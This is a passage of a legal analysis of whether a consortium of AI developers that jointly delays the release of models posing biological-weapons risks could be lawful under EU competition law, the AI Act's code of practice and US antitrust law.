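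The least certain part of the developers' case is their claim that they need an agreement. Hua and Belfield note that competition law is generally based on the assumption that a race produces better products, including safer ones. Developers who say that racing makes AI less safe must support this with evidence. Hua and Belfield were discussing the exemption in Article 101(3), but a court applying the Wouters exception would ask for similar proof.

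Some people inside the industry have described such pressure. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Jan Leike, who was OpenAI's head of alignment, responsible for making its models behave as intended, until he resigned in May 2024. He said safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Another safety researcher who left OpenAI later that year wrote that competitors who cut corners push everyone to speed up.

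A court would probably find an internal record more convincing, such as a message cutting a safety test from eight weeks to three because a rival had announced a launch. But a developer that handed over such a message would be admitting that it had neglected safety for commercial reasons. The members may therefore be reluctant to use their best evidence in their defence.

An opponent could also point to OpenAI's pause, which suggests that a developer can pause without an agreement. The members could answer that the pause lasted two weeks and interrupted training. This does not show that a company would keep a finished product off the market for 90 days while its rivals sold theirs.

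### Disclosure, limited release and public authorities

An opponent would suggest milder measures, and the members would have to show that none of them works as well as the hold.

They could, for instance, publish each model's test result and leave the release decision to its developer. Customers, investors and governments might then pressure the developer into waiting. But if the developer sold the model anyway, terrorists would know from the published result which one to buy.

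Limited release is a more serious alternative. Hua and Belfield suggested that developers could give dangerous work only to authorised users or remove the most dangerous parts. Leading companies have since done something similar. Anthropic first gave a preview of Mythos to trusted partners, who used it to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks, and OpenAI initially released GPT-5.6 to a small group at the US government's request. A hold that also keeps a model from vetted hospitals and vaccine laboratories would therefore be hard to justify, so the members should exempt them.

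These examples also raise the question of why companies need an agreement, since each limited access without one. *Just Security* answers by pointing to *distillation*, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a rival's. If several companies have comparable models, a foreign competitor needs access to only one of them to copy the capability, so one company's caution achieves little unless the others are cautious too. The same reasoning applies to a terrorist, who also needs only one model.

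The members could also ask public authorities to act. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development (Fortune, 2026). An opponent would cite this as proof that the developers thought slowing development was a task for governments. The CJEU also told the Slovak banks to take their complaint to the authorities.

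A request to an authority is an equally effective alternative only if the authority can respond before the launch. By August 2026 the US government had asked developers to let it review new frontier models for 30 days before release, but compliance was voluntary. According to *Just Security*, a company that wanted to allow more time might not do so alone, for fear of falling behind. An EU authority with the power to stop a dangerous model would weaken the members' case considerably.

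### A developer outside the group

A sixth developer, which has not joined, makes the remaining fifth of EU sales. If it already sells an equally dangerous model, the hold protects nobody and gives that developer 90 days to win extra customers. Anthropic has warned that a slowdown which lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe, and an opponent of the agreement would quote that warning.

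Whether the hold is suitable for its purpose therefore depends partly on how far behind the outsider is. *Just Security* cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that in mid-2026 openly downloadable models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months in 2025. If the gap in biology is similar, a 90-day hold would keep the capability off the market for the whole 90 days, but part of the hold will achieve nothing if the gap falls below that. The members should measure the gap regularly and shorten or drop the hold when the gap no longer justifies it.

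If the members pressed the outsider to comply, for example by asking cloud companies not to host its models, that would be a boycott, and the case of the Slovak banks shows that they could expect little sympathy. *ROGON* would not help them, because it concerned rules for the members' suppliers, not their rivals. The members may offer the outsider the same test on the same terms, but they must leave it free to refuse. This also helps them legally, because competition clearly survives while the outsider can sell.

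### When every new model fails

As models improve, a threshold that stops one launch in twenty this year may stop every launch next year. The members could then no longer argue that the hold removes little competition, and an authority would call it a moratorium.

A rule that eliminates all competition probably fails under the exception, however important its aim. A court would first have to decide what the members compete in. Hua and Belfield distinguish competition in existing technology from competition in innovation. The members would still compete for customers with the models they already sell, and they would still compete in innovation because the hold allows research and training.

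If each hold starts when that model fails its test, the developer that finishes first will usually still sell first, 90 days later than planned, and so keep the reward for being fastest. If all members instead wait for a common date, they launch together and nobody gains from having been ahead. Alaga and Schuett's scheme is closer to a common stop, because one failure halts similar work everywhere. It would do more to reduce the pressure to race, but it is also more likely to eliminate the competition that the third step of the proportionality test protects. No court has decided whether a temporary stop to all new models would eliminate that competition.

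### The same consortium under American law

Most of the likely members are American, so they would also need to comply with Section 1 of the Sherman Act. Felstead's 2025 study assessed Alaga and Schuett's variants under that law. A company that pauses voluntarily runs little risk, because it has made no agreement. A contract between developers to pause risks being illegal *per se*, meaning a court would condemn it as a restriction of output without considering any justification. Felstead thought separate contracts with a common auditor would be easier to defend, though less so if one developer's failure forced the others to stop. No American court has ruled on any of these variants.

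In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about television rights to college football games, the US Supreme Court did not apply the *per se* rule, because teams must agree on some restraints to have any games to sell. Felstead suggests that developers with an independent auditor and objective tests might argue by analogy for the more flexible rule of reason. They would have to show that AI models also need such cooperation, which is as doubtful as it is under *Tondela*.

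Even under the rule of reason, a US court might not accept safety as a justification. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. EU law is more permissive in principle. The Wouters exception allows a court to consider public safety for its own sake, but only if the agreement does not restrict competition by object.

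Congress may change the American position. On 23 July 2026, one senator and one representative from each party introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. The bill would protect companies that coordinate delays in developing or releasing AI to address listed risks, including AI help with biological weapons, according to a *Just Security* article by supporters of the bill who had developed an earlier proposal. Companies would have to notify the Department of Justice first, and prove that they acted in good faith and only to address those risks. Boycotts and price-fixing would remain illegal, according to a summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026).

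Such a law would not protect the consortium in Europe. In *Wood Pulp* (1988), American exporters relied on a US statute that exempted export cartels from American competition law. The CJEU held that the statute allowed such cartels but did not require them, so the exporters could have obeyed both legal systems. The 2026 bill would likewise permit developers to delay a release together but not require it.

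## A consortium tied to an EU code of practice

The American bill would permit developers to delay a release together. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, already requires each provider of the most capable models to control the risks its own models create, and a code of practice sets out how providers can do so. A consortium might therefore present a joint delay as a way of carrying out public policy.

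Whether that helps depends on what the public authorities have done. Competition law distinguishes sharply between giving the consortium the power to make rules, ordering its members to act, and merely approving their plan.

### Rules made with public power

When a private body exercises delegated public power, its rules are not decisions of undertakings, so Article 101 does not apply to them. It does not matter whether the rules restrict competition by object or are proportionate. This protection is much stronger than the Wouters exception, since it can cover even rules that fix prices.

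In paragraphs 29 to 34 of *ROGON*, the CJEU set out two ways a body can act as a public authority. It can exercise "prerogatives typical of a public authority", or it can use a regulatory power that a Member State has expressly conferred on it. In the second case, there must also be evidence that the body has to act in the general interest and under the state's effective control. The same body can be an undertaking when it sells tickets and a public authority when it makes rules under such a power (paragraph 31).

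*Cipolla* (2006), which the Court cited, involved an arrangement that passed scrutiny. Italy's national lawyers' council drafted a scale of fees, including minimum fees, but the scale had no force until the justice minister approved it. The minister could have the draft amended and had to consult other public bodies before approving it. The Court held that Italy had not handed the decision to the lawyers.

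In *Lietuvos notarų rūmai* (2024), by contrast, the Lithuanian chamber of notaries had statutory tasks, but the Court still treated its rules on calculating fees as the decision of an association of undertakings. A statutory role is evidently not enough to take a decision out of that category if the state does not control the decision. The Court had treated the haulage committee in *API* the same way for a similar reason.

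A state that uses such a body to induce firms to restrict competition voluntarily breaks EU law, but the body's binding rules still fall outside competition law (paragraph 30).

### Conduct that the law requires

Firms without any public power can escape Article 101 if the law leaves them no choice. In *Ladbroke* (1997), a case about betting on French horse races, the Court held that the competition rules cover only what firms do on their own initiative. The rules do not apply if national legislation requires the anticompetitive conduct or itself removes any possibility of competing. They still apply if the law leaves room for competition and the firms restrict it themselves.

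*Consorzio Industrie Fiammiferi* (2003) shows how fragile this defence is. Under a 1923 law, a consortium of Italian match manufacturers shared out production among its members, and the state fixed the retail price. A German manufacturer complained that it had difficulty selling its matches in Italy. The Court held that a competition authority must set aside national legislation that requires firms to infringe Article 101. The authority cannot punish the firms for past conduct that the legislation required, but it can punish them if they continue after its decision has become definitive. If the legislation merely encouraged the conduct, the authority can punish past conduct too, but it must take the legislation into account when setting the penalty.

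Even heavy regulation usually leaves companies some choice. In *Deutsche Telekom* (2010), a regulator controlled the company's wholesale charges and capped its retail prices. The Court still upheld a finding of abuse under Article 102, because the company could have raised its retail prices within the cap to stop squeezing its competitors' margins.

### Official approval

Approval gives no immunity, but a court may consider it. In *Tondela* the CJEU treated the league's apparent endorsement of the no-poach pact as part of the pact's context, and told the Portuguese court to verify the endorsement (paragraph 72).

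The league is a private association, so we can only infer that a regulator's endorsement would count in the same way. The inference is reasonable because a sector's regulation and institutions are also part of the context. But an endorsement is unlikely to help much, since the Irish beef processors lost despite their government's encouragement.

Firms also cannot count on an official's support to protect them from liability. In *Schenker* (2013), the Court held that a company could not avoid a fine by relying on its lawyers' advice or on a decision of a national competition authority. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, is not a competition authority, and its opinion would not bind national authorities or courts.

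### What the Act and the code require

AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), an unofficial copy of the AI Act as adopted, contains the provisions the code is based on. Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks) must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

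Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. In a footnote, Felstead calls this a "forcing function" for collaboration, because it raises safety standards across the industry in a coordinated way. This does not require any agreement between developers.

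Under Article 56 of the AI Act, the AI Office must encourage and facilitate codes of practice. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, including the wording of Article 56, but the code remains voluntary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act. A signatory may withdraw at any time.

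The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, as the chairs of the safety chapter explain in a statement published by the Future of Life Institute. The code appeared on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the Member States sit, later confirmed that it was an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and DeepSeek are not on the list.

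That chapter deals with the decision to release a model. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, give each signatory the following tasks:

1. It writes a safety framework and defines its own tiers of risk, based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the level the model has reached.
2. It identifies and analyses the model's risks. Four kinds of risk are compulsory subjects, and one of them is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
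3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, with a margin for error.
4. If they are not, it withholds or restricts the model as necessary, adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.
5. It gives the AI Office a report that justifies the release, normally by the day the model goes on sale.

The research centre CSET thinks these requirements go far beyond current industry practice. But each signatory makes every decision in the list itself. The code contains no common threshold for holding a model back, no waiting period and no vote among developers.

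The code does encourage some cooperation. Signatories recognise the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure, and they may use forecasts produced with other providers to estimate when their models will reach a higher tier. They may also agree to share information about risks, provided that they protect sensitive information and comply with "applicable Union law". The recitals and commitments do not name competition law, but "applicable Union law" includes Article 101.

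The AI Act mentions competition law only in passing. Under one recital, the Act should not affect practices that other EU law, including competition law, prohibits. The authorities that supervise AI products must also report each year any information that may be of interest for applying the competition rules, according to *Article 74*, a page of the European Commission's online guide to the Act. Neither provision exempts an agreement between developers, and the reporting duty could bring such an agreement to a competition authority's attention.

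### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when its powers to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls began, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). For models already on the market when the duties took effect, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

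Under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, the Commission may first demand documents from a provider. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it may evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It may then require the provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that disobeys faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

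The European Commission has said that it will focus on whether signatories adhere to the code. It must also take commitments made in the code into account when it sets a fine. A developer therefore has good reasons to sign and keep its commitments, but none of this obliges it to consult its competitors before a launch.

### Each signatory follows the code alone

Suppose Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each define their own risk tiers, test their own models and decide for themselves whether to release them. One of them finds that its new model would give a beginner too much help with a pathogen, and delays the launch. That company needs no defence under competition law, because it has not coordinated with anyone. Article 55 required it to reduce the risk, and it decided on its own to do so by delaying the launch.

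A challenger is unlikely to succeed in arguing that signing the same document makes the code an agreement between competitors. Each company sends its signature to the AI Office, and no company's commitment depends on another's. Independent experts led the drafting, and public bodies assessed the result. Even if a court found an agreement, the signatories would have promised to follow a procedure, and each could still set stricter tiers than its rivals.

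The harder problem is how a signatory responds when a competitor behaves badly. Some developers' frameworks contain *marginal-risk clauses*, which allow a developer to change its safety approach if rivals release capable but potentially unsafe models. The reasoning is that one more dangerous model adds little risk once a similar one is available. The signatories discussed these clauses on 17 July 2026 in their taskforce, which the AI Office chairs and which is meant to keep the application of the code coherent. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the AI Office said that developers should use the clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

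A developer may adopt such a clause on its own, since competition law allows a firm to adapt to its rivals' conduct. Signatories would take a greater risk if they told one another in the taskforce when they expected to use their clauses. That exchange of commercial plans would not become a public act just because an official chaired the meeting.

The clauses are also useful evidence for a consortium, which would have to prove that competition leads developers to neglect safety. A clause that lets a company relax its safeguards because of a rival comes close to an admission of this. An opponent would reply that the AI Office can limit the clauses without any agreement between competitors.

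### A common reading of the thresholds

Suppose several signatories agree on what the code means in practice. They settle on one test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, and on the score that puts a model in the highest tier. They might do this in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members Felstead lists as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

This is an agreement that the code does not require. Each signatory must define and justify its own tiers, so the defence of legal compulsion fails. Neither the Forum nor the signatories have any delegated public power. The agreement itself must therefore comply with Article 101.

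Much of the consortium's work would probably be compatible with Article 101. A shared test lets outsiders compare models, and the code expressly favours sharing evaluation methods. The code also defines "best practice" as what providers of the models it covers accept as the best way to manage risk, which assumes that they will develop some common views. If a common score only labels a model, and each developer still decides how to respond, the score does little to restrict competition.

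The agreement carries more legal risk if the label also determines whether the model may be sold. It is then the automatic hold discussed in the previous section, and citing the code at the top of the document would not change how a court classified it.

A common reading can also be too lenient. Developers that agree on the highest score they can plausibly defend no longer have to fear that a stricter rival will make them look careless. If they also agreed not to apply stricter thresholds, the arrangement would resemble the car manufacturers' agreement on small AdBlue tanks and make the public less safe. A lawful common reading should therefore set a minimum standard that any signatory may exceed.

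A safer way to reach the same result would be for the AI Office to publish a common threshold. Under the code's recitals, signatories must interpret the safety chapter in accordance with AI Office guidance. Each signatory could follow the threshold separately, and a public authority would have chosen it. Developers could submit test results and argue for a particular score, much as the car manufacturers were allowed to prepare a joint position on future emissions law.

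The signatories would have to leave the decision to the AI Office in fact as well as on paper. If they had already promised one another to use the score, official guidance that repeated it would not undo their agreement.

### A joint body with a veto

The third possibility is a board of signatories that can stop any member's launch by majority vote. Its supporters could point out that the code recognises outside influence on release decisions. A signatory's framework must describe whether input from external actors affects the decision to proceed, and by what process. Its report to the AI Office must say whether such input affected the decision.

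Those duties require a developer to make disclosures but not to seek anyone's permission, and the code leaves the final decision with the signatory. The veto is therefore the firms' own choice, like production quotas that a cartel sets without any law requiring them.

The board would also lack delegated public power. Nobody has expressly given it a veto, and no legislation requires its members to vote in the general interest. No public authority can correct a vote that protects a member's market share. After *API*, giving an AI Office official a seat on the board would not change this unless the official had the final say.

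*Tondela* left open whether competitors need a recognised association to use the Wouters exception. If they do, a board that the AI Office had publicly welcomed would have a better claim to be one than a board the members had simply set up. But recognition for helping to apply the code consistently is not the same as recognition as a regulator of releases.

Approval would not remove the board's conflict of interest or the risk of sharing the information it would need. Under the code, developers tell the AI Office how they intend to develop a model over the next six months and how more advanced models may differ from current ones. The AI Office must keep confidential information secret, but a board of competitors that received the same material would learn each member's plans.

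A design closer to *Cipolla* would avoid most of this. The developers could fund outside experts to review test results and send the AI Office a recommendation, and the AI Office would decide under its own powers. The Act already provides for a scientific panel of independent experts that can alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, so an opponent would ask why the developers also needed their own board.

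### Power conferred by the EU

The AI Office is an EU body, but the case law on delegated public power refers to Member States. *ROGON* requires that "the Member State concerned" confer the regulatory power and keep effective control. No court has ruled on whether a power conferred by EU legislation, under the Commission's control, would have the same effect.

There is a good argument that power conferred by the EU should count too. Rules made with public power fall outside Article 101 because their author is not acting as an undertaking, and that reason applies whichever public authority conferred the power. The other category in paragraph 29, prerogatives typical of a public authority, does not itself mention Member States.

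The closest precedent is an agricultural case, *APVE* (2017), in which French endive growers' organisations had coordinated minimum prices and quantities and exchanged commercial information. EU farm legislation gave recognised producer organisations tasks such as adjusting supply to demand. The Court held that coordination could escape Article 101 only if it took place within one recognised organisation and was strictly necessary for those tasks. So a task assigned by EU legislation can protect private firms, within narrow limits.

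Developers could not rely on that judgment directly. The treaty lets the EU legislature decide how far the competition rules apply to farming (Article 42 TFEU) but has no such provision for AI. The AI Act is ordinary legislation that ranks below the treaty, so a court would be reluctant to read an exemption from Article 101 into it, especially since the Act does not mention one.

The Commission also could not simply give a private board a veto. In *Meroni* (1958), a case about two private bodies that ran a scrap metal subsidy scheme, the Court held that an EU institution may delegate only clearly defined executive powers whose use it can supervise, not broad discretion. Deciding whether a model is too dangerous to sell takes a lot of judgement, so the Commission could probably delegate only a task such as running a fixed test, and would have to make the decision itself.

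The doubt about Member States matters less than it seems. Even if a court treated the EU like a state, developers would still need express conferral and effective control, and they have neither under the present Act.

### A regulator that can stop a release

The Commission's new powers make the consortium's aim easier to defend under the Wouters exception. The EU legislature decided that a systemic risk can justify keeping a model off the market, and the code requires every signatory to examine the risk that its models could help with biological weapons. A court could hardly call the same aim illegitimate when private firms pursue it.

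But necessity is harder to prove than a legitimate aim, and the AI Office's powers weaken the consortium's case for it, much as the existing road-safety rules weakened the case for the minimum price in *API*. An opponent could now argue that developers who fear a model is dangerous should report it to the AI Office, which can investigate it, restrict it and have its provider fined.

The members would have to show that the Commission's powers are not equally effective, and they have some good arguments. The Act does not require developers to obtain approval before a release. The AI Office may not receive a model's report until launch day. If the Office believes a signatory is acting in good faith, it may accept the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it receives an interim version without delay. Any evaluation then takes more time. This is a serious weakness for downloadable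 models, because a recall cannot delete copies people have already made.

The Commission's powers also protect only the EU market. A model it restricted in Europe could remain on sale elsewhere, and a terrorist could use it there. A worldwide hold would prevent that, but it would also restrict more competition and raise questions under other countries' laws.

These arguments support a short hold that gives the AI Office time to examine a model, but not a veto by competitors, since the members could close the gap by sending their results earlier and waiting for a reply. A hold that ended when the AI Office completed its review would be easier to justify than a fixed 90 days, although an agreement between rivals to wait would still need a defence. Even this shorter hold would lose its justification if the EU later introduced a compulsory review before release.

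The Act also lets a provider offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk during discussions with the AI Office about that risk, and the Commission may make them binding (Article 93(3)). A developer could commit in this way not to sell a particular model until it had passed a new test. The commitment would be enforceable, unlike a promise between competitors that infringes Article 101, and the Commission could fine a developer that broke it.

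The Commission could accept similar commitments from several developers, so that each knew its rivals were bound too. Each developer would have to negotiate separately, because agreeing on what to offer would still be coordination between competitors. The procedure also applies only to a risk that the AI Office has already begun to discuss with the provider, so developers could not use it to set up a general hold in advance.

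## The exemption in Article 101(3)

Article 101(3) exempts restrictive agreements whose economic benefits make up for the harm. It is the only defence left for a release agreement that restricts competition by object. It is also available for restrictions by effect, so developers whose agreement fails the Wouters test can also invoke it. Its conditions are harder to meet than those of the Wouters test, as the Court of Justice of the European Union (2023) noted in paragraph 189 of *Superleague*.

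### The four conditions

Paragraph 190 requires the parties to show that:

1. the agreement produces efficiency gains, by improving production or distribution or by promoting technical or economic progress;
2. users receive a fair share of the resulting profit;
3. every restriction is indispensable to those gains;
4. the agreement does not let the parties eliminate all effective competition for a substantial part of the products.

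An agreement that fails one condition loses the exemption.

An *efficiency gain* is an objective advantage to the market rather than an advantage to the parties. If two parcel companies agree to serve alternate villages, the fuel they save can count, but the extra profit from no longer undercutting each other cannot. The parties must establish the size of the gain and show that it compensates for the harm to competition (paragraph 192).

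*Users* include traders, intermediate buyers and final consumers. The Court requires a positive impact on "all users" in the markets concerned (paragraph 193). It took this requirement from *Asnef-Equifax* (2006), a case about a shared credit register. There it considered the effect on consumers as a group and accepted that some individuals might be worse off. If the agreement restricts competition by object, the national court must examine each category of users. For the football rules in *Superleague*, those categories included national associations, clubs, players, spectators and television viewers.

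To judge *indispensability*, a court compares the agreement with realistic alternatives and asks whether a less restrictive one would produce the same gains. It may not reject the agreement merely because it prefers another measure that restricts competition just as much (paragraph 197).

Under the last condition, a large combined market share suggests that the parties could eliminate competition, but it is only one factor. A court can also consider whether the agreement closes one way of competing and leaves others open (paragraph 198).

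The party that wants the exemption must prove all of this with convincing arguments and evidence. The Court requires a "sufficient degree of probability", not certainty, that the gains will arise and reach users. If the evidence requires an answer and the opponent gives none, a court may treat the burden of proof as met (paragraph 191).

*Royal Antwerp* imposes the same burden on the football federations, whether their quotas for home-grown players restrict competition by object or by effect. The federations would have to show that the quotas lead clubs to train more players, or train them better, and that this benefits the users of professional football. Saying that training young players is worthwhile would not be enough.

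### Why public-interest aims fit badly

The Court accepted that FIFA's and UEFA's approval rules might be legitimate in principle, because they could help keep competitions open and redistribute money within football. But it held that such aims, "however laudable", do not release the associations from proving "genuine, quantifiable efficiency gains" (paragraph 196). A court applying Article 101(3) assesses how much the agreement benefits the people in the market, rather than whether its aim is legitimate and its means proportionate, as it would under the Wouters exception.

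Suppose several paint manufacturers agree to stop using a pigment that poisons the miners who dig it up. The new paint works no better and costs slightly more. The miners gain a great deal, but they do not buy the paint. Their health could count directly under the Wouters exception, whereas under Article 101(3) the manufacturers would have to show how buyers of the paint benefit.

The Court took a strict view in *MasterCard*, a 2014 case about card fees that fell on shops. It held that advantages for cardholders could not by themselves make up for the harm when shops gained nothing appreciable. Yet cardholders were at least customers of the same payment system, which the miners are not.

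Economic arguments fit better under Article 101(3) than under the Wouters exception. Correcting a market failure, for example, is naturally an efficiency gain, but after *RRC Sports* it is too economic an aim for the Wouters exception.

### The washing-machine decision

The best precedent for counting wider benefits is a Commission decision exempting an agreement on washing machines. According to Agence Europe's *Commission authorises agreement between European producers and importers of washing machines* (2000), the producers had promised to stop making machines in the worst energy classes, D to G, and to stop importing them into the EU. The parties belonged to the European Council of Manufacturers of Domestic Appliances (CECED), which notified the agreement in October 1997, when firms still had to ask the Commission for an exemption. The parties included virtually all European manufacturers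 and importers, as vLex reports, and the exemption lasted until the agreement expired at the end of 2001.

The agreement removed the cheapest machines from the shops, but the Commission found that buyers would recover the higher price through lower electricity bills within 9 to 40 months. It also estimated that the benefits to society from less pollution at power stations were more than seven times the extra purchase cost, and said that these benefits would give consumers a fair share even if individual buyers gained nothing.

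That last statement would help an AI release consortium. The CECED manufacturers kept whole products off the market because of harm to third parties, as a release hold would. The letters on the machines came from an EU energy label, so shoppers could already see which ones wasted electricity. The Commission must have thought that this information alone was not enough, and developers could use that point to answer an opponent who says they should simply publish their test results.

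The decision is weaker authority than it appears, because buyers also saved money, so the Commission did not need to rely on society's gain alone. No court reviewed its reasoning, and it predates *MasterCard*. The Commission applied a similar approach at least once more, to agreements on dishwashers and electric water heaters. European Sources Online records that the Commission closed both cases because the energy savings and environmental benefits outweighed the restrictions. Those benefits were much easier to measure than the prevention of an attack, because an engineer can calculate how much electricity an appliance uses.

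### What the 2023 Guidelines allow

The Commission's Horizontal Guidelines, adopted in June 2023, explain how it assesses agreements between competitors. According to Colangelo (2024), the Commission cautiously confirms its traditional position in the new chapter on sustainability, but shows some openness to broader benefits.

AI safety might fall within the sustainability chapter. Its definition of sustainability covers economic, environmental and social development, including human rights, according to Slaughter and May's *European Commission clarifies sustainability rules in revised Horizontal Guidelines*. Preventing an epidemic is at least as social an aim as many that the Commission evidently had in mind. But classifying an AI safety agreement as a sustainability agreement would make little difference, because it would still have to meet all four conditions of Article 101(3).

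The Guidelines recognise three kinds of benefit to consumers (law firm Simmons & Simmons, *Sustainability in the Commission's Revised Horizontal Guidelines*). If a cleaning product's new formula cleans better, the buyer has an *individual use benefit*. A buyer who values the new formula because it does less damage to the environment has an *individual non-use benefit*, which the manufacturers might prove with a survey of what people would pay for it. If the formula makes rivers cleaner for everyone, that is a *collective benefit*.

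Collective benefits count only if the people who receive them include, or substantially overlap with, consumers in the affected market. In one example from the Guidelines, drivers who buy cleaner fuel also breathe the cleaner air. In another, people who buy clothes made of sustainable cotton mostly live far from the fields where farmers use less water and fertiliser, so that benefit probably does not count. Even where there is an overlap, the parties must show how much of the benefit goes to the consumers, and that share must outweigh what those consumers lose. *Clearing the air?*, by the consultancy Copenhagen Economics, notes that the Commission kept this position in the final text.

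For standards, the chapter has what Colangelo calls a soft safe harbour. The Commission considers a sustainability standard unlikely to cause appreciable harm if:

- the procedure is transparent and open to all interested competitors;
- nobody has to join, and those who do may apply stricter standards;
- the participants exchange only the sensitive information they need;
- access to the result is effective and non-discriminatory;
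- either the standard does not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or the participants have no more than 20% of any affected market.

The draft had also required a mechanism for monitoring compliance, but the Commission dropped that requirement, according to the law firm Stibbe's *Solace for companies seeking guidance on sustainability agreements*. The general chapter on standard-setting contains similar guidance on open, voluntary standards.

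The five developers in the example consortium make four fifths of EU sales, so they would have to show that their standard does not significantly raise prices or reduce quality. They could probably show this for a test that only labels models, but not easily for a binding hold, because customers would have to use an older model for up to 90 days.

Stibbe notes that agreements also fall outside Article 101 if they only ensure compliance with sufficiently precise rules in binding international treaties. Treaties prohibit biological weapons, but none sets the highest score an AI model may reach and still be sold. If governments agreed on such a threshold, developers who jointly promised to comply would be in a far better legal position.

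### Whose benefits should count

According to Slaughter and May, the UK and Dutch competition authorities took a more ambitious view of fair share than the Commission. The Dutch authority's draft guidelines contained the best argument for this view. When demand for a product harms others, it can be fair not to compensate its buyers fully for losing it. A rule that requires full compensation treats the buyers of a dangerous product as if they had a right to keep the benefit while strangers suffer the harm.

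The treaty wording leaves room for this view. It refers to "consumers" without requiring them to be consumers of the same product, and "economic progress" could include avoiding an economic disaster. Distinguishing between markets can also produce odd results. A safety agreement among sellers of AI to the public would have a stronger case for exemption than the same agreement among sellers to banks, even though an epidemic would be just as bad in both cases.

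However, competition authorities have no mandate to take money from one group to benefit another. Parliaments do that through taxes and regulation, and voters can remove their members. Firms also choose which public benefits to pursue, and may choose those that let them charge more. A court that added up all the gains to society would have to weigh paint prices against miners' lung health, using only the firms' own estimates.

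These objections are strongest when a legislature could act and has decided not to, and weaker when the danger develops faster than legislation. But *MasterCard*, which *Superleague* cites, supports the narrower approach. The Guidelines do not bind the courts, so a judge could revive the reasoning in CECED, but developers would be unwise to rely on that.

### The four conditions applied to the consortium

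An avoided catastrophe can plausibly count as an efficiency gain, though no EU court has decided this. The gain is better described as a lower risk of attack than as an attack prevented. The members can try to prove that the hold probably reduces the risk, but they will almost certainly fail to prove that it prevents an attack, because on any one occasion it will most likely prevent nothing. Lower risk is still a benefit. Most seat belts never save anyone's life, but they make cars safer, and people pay for that.

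The members could also look for gains inside the market. Hua and Belfield argue that cooperation between AI companies can increase consumer trust and adoption. A business that builds its software on a model also benefits if the authorities are less likely to withdraw that model after a scandal. These gains are smaller than the benefit of avoiding an epidemic, but they clearly reach users.

The users are the companies and individuals who buy access to the members' models, including companies that resell that access as part of their own products, and those companies' customers. An epidemic would threaten these people too, so those who benefit overlap with the customers, as the Guidelines require. But an accountant who has to wait three months for a better model receives only one person's share of the protection.

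The members might commission a survey showing that customers would pay more for AI from developers who take part in the hold. An opponent would reply that a careful developer could then charge extra for its caution, so it needs no agreement. Hua and Belfield themselves describe responsible development as an essential aspect of competition between AI companies. The members could answer that a customer who switches to one careful developer is still exposed to everyone else's models. The customer would be paying for a hold that all the leading developers observe, which no developer can sell alone.

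This answer also helps to show that the restriction is indispensable. The law firm De Brauw (2025) describes a "first mover disadvantage", in which a company that adopts costly green practices loses customers to cheaper competitors, so nobody goes first. Developers would say that the same happens to a company that holds back a finished model. They would still have to show why milder measures, such as limited release or an early report to the AI Office, would not reduce the risk as much, and why the hold must last a fixed 90 days.

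CECED also helps the members on the fourth condition. Nearly the whole industry had joined that agreement, but the manufacturers still competed on price, brand and performance. A hold that stops one launch in twenty leaves a similar degree of competition. If every leading developer's next model fails the test, the outcome depends on whether customers regard last year's models as adequate substitutes. If they do, competition survives. If businesses will pay only for the newest capabilities, the hold may eliminate competition in a substantial part of the products, in which case the exemption fails however great the danger. A definite end date could help the members here, as the beef judgment allows.

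### The calculation the members would have to defend

The members would need to compare the risk that the hold removes with the losses from waiting. With invented figures, the calculation for one model might look like this.

The *cost of delay* is what customers lose while the model is off the market. If ten million customers in the EU each lose €50 of benefit over 90 days, the cost is €500 million. This figure excludes any increase in the price of rival models, and such an increase would make the members' case harder.

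The *loss avoided* is the damage that an attack would do. Suppose an attack would kill 100,000 people in the EU and cause €200 billion in economic disruption. If each death is valued at €3 million, the deaths account for €300 billion, and the total loss is €500 billion.

The *reduction in probability* is the product of three factors. Suppose there is a 1 in 50 chance that someone would try to use the model for an attack during those 90 days, and a 1 in 10 chance that the attempt would succeed. Suppose also that half of the successful attackers would have succeeded without this model, perhaps by using the sixth developer's. The hold then reduces the probability of a successful attack by 1/50 × 1/10 × 1/2, or 1 in 1,000.

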